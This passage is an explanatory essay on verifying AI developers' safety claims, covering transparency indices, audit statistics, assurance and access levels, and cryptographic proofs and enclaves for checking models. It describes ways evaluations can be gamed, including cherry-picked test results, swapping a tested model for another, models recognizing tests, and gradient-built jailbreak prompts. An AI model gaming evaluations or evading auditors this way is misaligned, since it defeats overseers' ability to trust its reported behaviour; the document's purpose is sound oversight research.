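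A company can earn a high transparency score without behaving well. The 2023 paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives the example of a developer that admits to paying data workers one cent an hour. It would earn the point for disclosing wages, while a developer that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. A company can likewise earn a point for publishing the risk level at which it would withhold a model, even if that level is recklessly high. The researchers work from companies' reports and public documents, without inspecting data centers or training records, so a false answer with the right details could score as well as an honest one. The 2023 paper also warns of "transparency-washing", in which companies use openness to appear responsible and to fend off stricter regulation.

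### The case for openness

AI systems are hard to understand, and one response is to explain them to the public instead of opening them up. In *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada consider this a loss. They distinguish between letting outsiders see original material, such as documents, data or code, and telling outsiders about it. A company that only describes the material chooses what to include and how to frame it, and the original stays secret. By this distinction, a system card mostly tells outsiders about a system.

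Busuioc, Curtin and Almada mainly criticize the draft of the EU's AI Act, in particular its rules for high-risk systems. The draft required providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. A provider could meet this requirement with instructions and performance statistics. The draft gave people affected by a system's decisions no right to information about it. Regulators could demand training data and, where necessary, source code, but confidentiality rules restricted what they could pass on to parliaments, journalists or watchdog groups. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada conclude that the draft strengthened secrecy even though it used the language of transparency.

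They are also skeptical of technical explanations. Common methods build a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The simpler model may weigh factors differently from the original or use different factors. Two methods can also give different reasons for the same decision, and a model's owner can adjust the explanation to hide bias from an auditor. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original.

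The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly answers these criticisms. It lets people complain to the authorities that supervise the market, which the draft did not. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, though this doesn't let them examine any more for themselves.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue that lay readers are not the only audience for the originals. Most people could do nothing with them, since a neural network's parameters explain nothing to someone who simply looks at them. But journalists, academics and advocacy groups act as "fire alarms" for regulators and parliaments, which have powers but often don't know where to use them. Secrecy prevents these groups from raising the alarm. In the Netherlands, tax authorities relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background in childcare benefit assessments.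 When families challenged the results, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada consider openness necessary for accountability but not sufficient, and if information comes out and nothing follows, they blame the institutions that failed to use it.

Publication also reaches experts whom nobody thought to invite. In 2024, OpenAI published results from biological-risk tests of its o1-preview model. According to Transformer, an independent analyst praised the company for sharing them but concluded that the multiple-choice tests could not settle whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The analysis exposed a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, an error that a test's designers can easily overlook, though it didn't show that the model was dangerous. The analyst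 needed only the published results, not a contract or permission. Nobody could have done the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro during the weeks when Google had published nothing about its safety tests.

### The costs of publishing

Some of developers' reasons for withholding information are better than others. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that attackers could use details of its training data to plant corrupted material in the data. It also said that competitors or bad actors could work out its methods by combining figures for computing and model size with other details.

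Security researchers have argued about the risk to attackers' targets for more than a century. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, so that only the key has to stay secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this lesson to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but argue that relying on secrecy is dangerous because an attacker may find a hidden flaw before anyone friendly does. Secrecy also prevents other designers from learning from the mistake.

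Security researchers accept that some disclosures should be delayed. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells the developer privately, then publishes after a delay that allows time for a fix. Many companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix problems promptly.

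The security argument applies well to the design of safeguards and the methods of safety tests, where criticism can lead to repairs, but badly to instructions for making a pathogen, because no developer can patch human biology. A developer can withhold the most dangerous prompts and answers and still explain its test methods. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, already made a similar choice in another area by describing how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that this level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

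Trade secret claims are harder to judge from outside. IBM published nearly everything the index covers and remains in business, but it put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to lose. A company that names its computing provider one year and declines to the next is unlikely to be protecting a trade secret. A claim of secrecy deserves more weight when the developer explains, item by item, what a competitor could do with the information, as Google did for some indicators.

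Training data and chat logs can contain personal information, and deleting names may not protect the people concerned. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some Netflix subscribers by comparing a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings with public reviews. Developers can publish aggregate figures instead. Anthropic has released findings from a million Claude conversations, so readers can learn what people use the model for without seeing the conversations. Protecting privacy this way means that readers must trust Anthropic's sorting and do not get the direct view that Busuioc, Curtin and Almada want.

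Finally, a test can lose its value once its questions are public, because they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly measure memory. As in Kerckhoffs's division between system and key, a developer can publish the test's design, grading rules and some retired questions while keeping the live questions secret. Outside experts can then criticize the test, as the analyst did with o1-preview, but someone other than the developer must run the live questions to confirm the reported score.

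## Verification: how a claim is checked

An outsider might check a developer's test score, how much computing went into a training run, whether a list of incidents is complete, or which model answered a customer's question. The steps of verification are much the same in each case.

The checker first specifies which system the claim covers, under what conditions, and what would make it true. "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to test, so it has to be restated as something like "this version, with its usual filters on, gives harmful help on fewer than one in 1,000 requests for it". The version and settings matter because the same model can behave differently from one product to the next. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which a developer loosens a filter, adds a tool or routes some users to another model, so last month's test result no longer describes what customers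 use.

Next, before seeing any results, the checker names the evidence that would refute the claim. Someone who decides afterwards can usually find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. A failure rate above one in 1,000, under an agreed definition of harmful help, would refute the safeguard claim, and a fourth incident would refute "we had three incidents".

The checker then has to obtain that evidence from a source the developer hasn't filtered, and test it. Testing may mean repeating the developer's experiment, regrading its answers or comparing its statement with its logs. Finally, the checker states the remaining doubt. Brundage and colleagues give a good example in a sample conclusion, which states that the evaluation lasted three weeks, used the model's programming interface (API) and found no evidence of a capability, without claiming that the capability doesn't exist.

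### Correct and complete

A statement can be correct and still mislead by leaving something out. If a developer lists ten datasets that it used for training, a checker can ask whether the model was really trained on those ten and whether the developer used any others. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* borrows the term precision for the first question and recall for the second.

Precision is much easier to check than recall. A model usually predicts text it trained on better than similar text it didn't train on, so a tester can compare the two. To check recall, outsiders can use statistical methods to test whether a particular collection of books went into the model, but they can't test for a collection they haven't thought of. Failing to get a book out of a model doesn't prove that the book wasn't in the training data, because a model can memorize a text without ever reproducing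 it.

An outsider could confirm Anthropic's three reported security incidents from a handful of records. But to confirm that there were no others, the outsider would need to know that the list of runs was complete and that the review of those runs hadn't missed any incidents.

Auditors can check for omissions by comparing a company's disclosures with an independent total. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company uses its computing power. If the models it has declared account for only 80% of the computing power it used, auditors can ask about the rest. They can also pull logs at random, compare public documents with internal ones, and give employees a protected way to report what is missing, perhaps with a reward. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as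 financial auditors already do.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, show how an auditor might use evidence to decide whether an AI system meets a requirement. They write *f* for the system and *g(f)* for a number that measures how far it falls short of the requirement. The system complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. For a safeguard, *g(f)* could be the true failure rate minus the highest rate allowed. The auditor can't observe *g(f)* directly and has to infer its sign from a limited set of inputs and outputs.

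The auditor also needs a starting presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Under a presumption of compliance, the null hypothesis is *g(f)* ≤ 0, and the burden of proof is on the auditor. The developer then has little reason to hand over data, since the presumption holds unless the auditor has strong enough evidence to reject it. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the null hypothesis is *g(f)* > 0, and the developer has to supply enough evidence to reject it, so withholding data hurts its case.

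New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, it calls for "statistically significant" audits without naming the null hypothesis or specifying how many years of hiring data an employer must provide. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, employers do best by providing as little data as they can. A significance test can also only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so if the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant finding of fairness.

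Setting up the test also shows how much access the auditor needs. Local Law 144 concerns outcomes, namely the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. Cen and Alur think an auditor probably needs only black-box access and a realistic set of applicants to estimate those rates. Black-box access isn't enough to check a claim about why a developer made a design choice, because the model's outputs don't reveal anyone's intentions.

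*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) proposes a test for giving the weaker side more evidence. This is a less drastic remedy than changing the presumption when one side holds all the evidence. A court would first compare what each side has, and would continue only if the side asking for evidence can't prove its claim without it. The court would then weigh the benefits and risks of the requested access against those of the least access that would let that side establish the elements of its legal claim. The test suits lawsuits, where a judge can order documents one by one, but it would be slow for a regulator that has to judge a new model every few weeks.

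### What a clean test of 100 prompts shows

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail on at most one harmful prompt in 1,000, but the true rate is ten times higher, at one in 100. A tester sends 100 randomly chosen harmful prompts. The safeguards handle each one correctly with probability 0.99, so the chance that the tester sees no failures, and therefore finds nothing wrong with the claim, is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

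Suppose the developer runs five of these tests on a system with a 1% failure rate and publishes only the best one. The chance that every test contains at least one failure is about 0.63^5, or 10%, so the developer gets a clean result to publish about 90% of the time. Everything it publishes about that test is true, but the result is very weak evidence that the system's failure rate is below 1%.

The complete log, however, covers all five tests and their 500 prompts. The reader would expect about five failures across them, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. A checker therefore needs the log of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned or considered faulty. Cen and Alur similarly warn that, even when each audit uses fresh data, the chance that at least one reaches a wrong conclusion grows with the number of audits, and that the problem is worse if nobody fixed that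 number in advance.

A single honest test also supports less than it may seem to. A failure rate of up to just under 3%, about 30 times the rate the developer claimed, is reasonably consistent with 100 clean answers. This limit is the 95% upper bound, found by solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 for *p*. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean prompts, so it takes about 300 of them to support a rate below 1% and about 3,000 to support a rate below one in 1,000.

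The result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove that the failure rate is above one in 1,000, a single failure in 100 prompts isn't enough by the usual 5% standard, because a system exactly at the permitted rate would show at least one failure in almost 10% of such tests. Two failures would be enough. But the system that fails on 1% of prompts produces two or more failures in only 26% of tests, so the auditor would fail to prove the violation about three times out of four. If the developer must prove compliance instead, it needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure, which this system has almost no chance of achieving.

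All of these figures depend on the prompts being a fair sample of the ones that matter. The sample may be roughly fair for ordinary users, but an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random and will keep trying until one works, then reuse it. A failure rate of one in 10,000 offers little protection if the failing prompt is easy to find. Testers can search in a similar way, choosing each prompt based on the previous answers. Cen and Alur expect this to catch more violations for the same rate of false alarms.

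Random sampling is also a poor way to check that something never happened. If an outsider read 3,000 randomly chosen runs from the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed and found no further incidents, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed incidents would be about one run in 1,000, so the company could still have missed around 140. The outsider would have to search all of the runs, probably with the help of AI, and then find out how often that search misses an incident.

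### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high AAL could find that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What auditors still assume | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
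|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety arguments; past incidents; interviews with staff | The sampled areas resemble the rest, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
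| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; training data; computing records; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits; several separate audit teams | Nobody has invented a completely new evasion or broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 |

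Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They define that second group only loosely, suggesting it could mean companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a great deal when a company publishes only the best of five tests. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but mostly trust the company's account of the tests it ran. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and read the logs, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to notice if the company has selected favorable results. Auditors at this level also compare the model they are examining with the one customers use. They would probably still miss a training run the company had deliberately hidden. At AAL-3, auditors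 should catch a large hidden run, and at AAL-4, which borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, they should catch even fairly small ones.

Higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the parts they examined. They may test a flagship model that behaves well while a research model with wider permissions runs inside the company. They may approve components that become dangerous in combination, or find the public API secure while thieves could copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms are a real example.

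The risk of leaks is probably a bigger obstacle to deeper audits than money. Large developers can afford several million dollars a year, but they have reason to fear that auditors will leak or lose their weights, training data and security plans. Cryptographers and chip designers have been working on ways to check a claim while keeping that evidence secret.

### Sealing the evidence in advance

Joshua Kroll and colleagues brought these methods into the debate about automated decisions by governments and companies, such as the lottery for some US visas, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing a system's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it treats people fairly. An agency could instead commit to its rules before seeing any applications, and later prove that it had applied those rules to everyone.

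A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later. The developer runs the file and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. The developer then publishes the string and keeps the file and the number private. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The random number prevents outsiders from working out the contents by guessing. If the developer later shows the file and the number to an auditor, the auditor can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the published string.

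Developers could seal many kinds of evidence this way. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers possible agreements between the United States, China and other countries. One of its sample rules would have developers send at least one independent body a commitment to every saved copy of a model in training, without revealing the models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *safety cases we can check together 2*, points out that "Model 4.5" may refer to one model today and a different one tomorrow. It proposes that developers publish a hash of each deployed version and store the test runs that a system card is based on in a record that they can't alter.

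A record like that would help with the five tests. If the developer has to enter each test before running it, a reader can see that there were five and ask for the other four. The developer could still run a test without entering it, though. A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed since the developer sealed it, but not that the record was true or complete at the time.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

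A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be "the model with this published fingerprint, given this question, produced this answer". *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the fingerprint) and returns a proof with each answer. The user checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

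Roughly speaking, the provider writes out the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. It commits to the intermediate values, then shows that randomly chosen combinations of the equations balance. The random numbers come from hashing what the provider has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient ones. A provider that changed even one step would almost certainly fail this check. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error bound of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, for one such system. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the provider also masks the numbers it reveals so that they give away nothing about the weights.

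To prove a test score, a developer repeats this for every question. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) packaged such proofs into attestations that a model with fixed, secret weights had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness. They were the first to do this across a range of real-world models. Users no longer had to trust the developer's reported score or repeat the test.

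For years, these proofs took too much computation to be practical for large language models. A 2024 system, zkLLM, could handle models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

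Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the model's weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, and that a single H100 graphics chip proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in around 20 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

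Generating a proof still takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as an efficient system needs to process the same text. That is far too much for every conversation with a popular chatbot, but it may be acceptable for a safety test. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours, and an auditor could check all of the proofs on one computer in about 14 hours. A developer could therefore generate proofs for the long test needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, provided that each prompt and answer fits within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours far exceed that limit.

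Sable, Solberg's system, also appeared in November 2026. It allows more text but reveals more about the model. On one graphics chip, it proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents, and it can handle 16,384 tokens. Its proofs cover every token of the answer, while FlashProve's cover only one by default, though Anthropic has also tested checking every token with no measurable loss of speed. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

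FlashProve and Sable also prove a slightly different calculation from the one developers normally run. Ordinary AI chips use rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the number of requests a chip handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that comes out the same every time, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's tests, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, and it scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Maverick, and none matched its top choices all the way through.

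A proof that the whole-number version of a model refused 3,000 harmful prompts doesn't show that the ordinary version would have refused them. A developer could solve this problem by serving customers the whole-number version. Sable presents software that does this, and with many requests at once it runs at 79% of the speed of a comparable ordinary system. If the developer served the ordinary version instead, someone would have to test whether the two versions refuse the same prompts.

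*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by leaving the ordinary model unchanged and checking a random sample of its calculation steps, allowing for rounding. The arithmetic resembles that of the 100-prompt test. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the checker samples *k* pieces of it, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. The default settings catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, because all of the work is then wrong, but a provider could skip just under half of the computation undetected. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 6.6 times as many samples. The scheme is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Its main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds for one response.

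A checker who is allowed to see part of the model can use methods that need even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all of the calculation's intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12, but the provider also has to reveal the weights along that path. Other methods compare statistical fingerprints of a model's activity. Song notes that these work well if the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. An ordinary customer never has them, but an auditor with white-box access might, and would then have little need for a zero-knowledge proof.

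Cryptographers have tried to prove facts about training too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Its proofs took 16 to 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, excluding the initial commitment to the weights. Frontier models are trained on trillions of tokens, so nobody is close to proving a developer's complete account of what went into one.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

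The test questions are public in the attestations that South and colleagues built, so a developer could train its model on them in advance. Running the test in a secure enclave can keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the tester. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how an audit might run inside an enclave. The enclave starts up from known software and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key. Outsiders compare the software with a version they trust and check the signature against the chip maker's public key. If both checks pass, the developer encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the auditor's code and questions on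 the model and releases a single overall result. If the model is too large, the enclave can compress it in a way that lets outsiders confirm that the smaller copy came from the original.

Enclaves avoid most of the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require because the chip simply runs the model. Businesses already use them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models this way and describes the approach as increasingly practical. Enclaves are less established in audits of AI developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried mutually secret evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on H100 chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that weren't in production. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave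 hosting, has since described work with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of the think tank Pour Demain on evaluations that go beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

An enclave also requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof, because anyone who relies on it has to believe that the chip maker's keys are safe and its design is sound. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA's documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the H100 protects against. This is a problem for oversight because the developer being checked may have the chip in its own building. Putting the enclave in a data center that neither side controls would reduce the risk. Song adds that the method depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

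Releasing only one overall result protects the weights but limits what the auditor can learn. An auditor who sees a score of 98% can't tell whether the other 2% were harmless mistakes or detailed instructions for making a pathogen. An experienced tester who could read the answers might also notice that the model seemed to recognize the test. The two sides can agree to release more, such as the failed answers, but the auditor learns more about the model with each addition.

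### What a valid proof leaves open

For now, the most useful proof may be one that the model in use is the model evaluators tested. Without it, a developer could have evaluators test a cautious version and then release a different one. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that participants considered such a proof feasible with current methods. FlashProve's intended users include evaluators, but Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

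The software that checks a proof can have faults. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing about the weights. But Help Net Security explains that the protocol exists in a paper, in Lean and in the code that runs, and that the team doesn't promise all three agree. The fast checking program has matched the slower Lean version on every test so far. Infobae notes that the time it takes to produce a proof might also reveal something about the weights.

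The proof also covers only the computation. It ties a reply to a model without showing that the reply is true, as Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out. Likewise, it can tie a test score to a model without showing that the test is a good one. A developer could write 3,000 mild questions about biology, have its model refuse all of them, and produce a valid proof that it did. A biosecurity specialist such as SecureBio, whose prompts exposed the gaps in GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, still has to read the questions and decide whether a dangerous model would fail them.

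## Access: what evaluators may examine and what it lets them find

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can report which requests it refused. She needs more access to find out whether the model nearly complied, whether it recognized the test, or whether the developer ran an earlier test that went worse. Developers resist giving deeper access, so it matters how much each kind adds to what she can find.

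### Four kinds of access

To answer a question, a language model splits the text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to turn one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The final layer gives every possible next token a score, or logit, which the software converts into a probability before it picks a token. Researchers can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in any of these numbers would affect a result such as the chance of a harmful answer.

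*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how much of a system an evaluator can see and change. Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers what the developer knows about how it built, tested and deployed the model, and it can accompany any of the other three.

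| Access | A question it can answer | Why less access would not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model refuse a dangerous request when the evaluator rewords it? | The developer's documents cover only the prompts that the developer tried |
| Grey-box | How close did the model come to complying? | An answer shows the tokens that the software picked, without the ones it nearly picked |
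| White-box | Would the model behave worse if its internal signs of recognizing a test were suppressed? | The evaluator has to change activations while the model runs |
| Outside-the-box | Did the developer run an earlier test with a worse result? | A model's weights contain no record of its developer's tests |

Grey-box access matters because attackers can repeat a request. Suppose a model usually refuses a dangerous request but would begin its answer with "Sure" one time in 10,000. An evaluator who only reads answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing this. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible first token could find it by asking once.

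Outside-the-box access is a poor substitute for access to the trained model. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider what an auditor could conclude from each part of a system separately. Training data alone can't show whether a hiring tool discriminates, because a developer could build both a fair and an unfair tool from the same data. The training procedure reveals the developer's aims and shortcuts, and probably the most trade secrets, but the same procedure can also produce very different models. An untrained model shows how the parts fit together. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm in this form, readers learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but they couldn't tell how the finished system behaved, which only the trained model can show. Cen and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access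 to inspecting every component as well.

### Access levels

An evaluator who has all of a model's weights but only two days to work will not find much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate dimensions. It combines them into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

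| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box use of several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; switches for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over how the software picks tokens; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning toward any goal that the evaluator defines; direct tests of the filters |
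| Information | The model's standing instructions; topics in the training data; statements about internal test results; how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed test methods; settings for tools and for generating answers | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
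| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significant jumps in capability | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

Evaluators have often had much less time than this. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. More access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer questions. But evaluators also need time to use what they receive, and a thousand pages of internal reports would be little help to someone with a week to test a model.

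In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for frontier developers. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

These levels describe what evaluators receive, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. The two scales don't correspond, since even an audit at the lowest assurance level can include logits, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. Papers also define the colors differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave out the permission an evaluator most needs, so it would be safer to list each permission.

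Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors could run any white-box method on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors might develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and secure rooms at the developer's offices for auditors who need unrestricted access.

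### The argument over black-box audits

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of leading AI models had only black-box access and limited documents. Casper and colleagues feared that this would become a standard. They argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead regulators and the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

Their main objection is that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, make them, and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Attackers can still use them against a closed model, because prompts built on an open model sometimes work on others. Some of the most effective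 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came about this way.

Black-box tests that find no failure can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box tester could compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, and find no difference in the examples tried. A white-box auditor could train a classifier to guess users' politics from the chatbot's activations. If no classifier could do better than chance, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adapting to users' politics, because it would lack the information needed to do so.

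Fine-tuning can also reveal knowledge that a model's refusals hide in black-box tests. Safety training can make a model refuse requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, and researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. This test is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, or if someone might steal it.

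Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, answers five of these criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She says she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated actual people. She concedes that black-box audits can't isolate the faulty component or explain a system's reasoning, but denies that this is a flaw. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether a system harms a group, such as Black patients. She argues that finding out what went wrong is a job for whoever fixes the system, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and doesn't care about a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests.

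O'Neil is right about harms that have already happened often enough to show up in records. If a lender has used a scoring tool on 200,000 applicants, its records can show whether equally creditworthy groups got different results, and the tool's activations would add little. An unreleased frontier model has no such history, and no one should wait for one before asking whether the model helps people make weapons. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about harms of that kind, which are rare, severe or provoked by an attacker.

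The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Neil gets her historical data from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists on it, and nobody could get it by querying a public interface. This is close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The two sides also have different users in mind. An agency may only have to decide whether a tool discriminates, while someone contesting a decision may want to know which of the developer's choices led to it, as Cen and colleagues point out.

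Google took a position similar to O'Neil's when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and at the time there was little evidence on how much access any particular audit needs.

### Three audits with varying access, data and computing power

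Goyal and colleagues have since measured this for three audit tasks. In each, they trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

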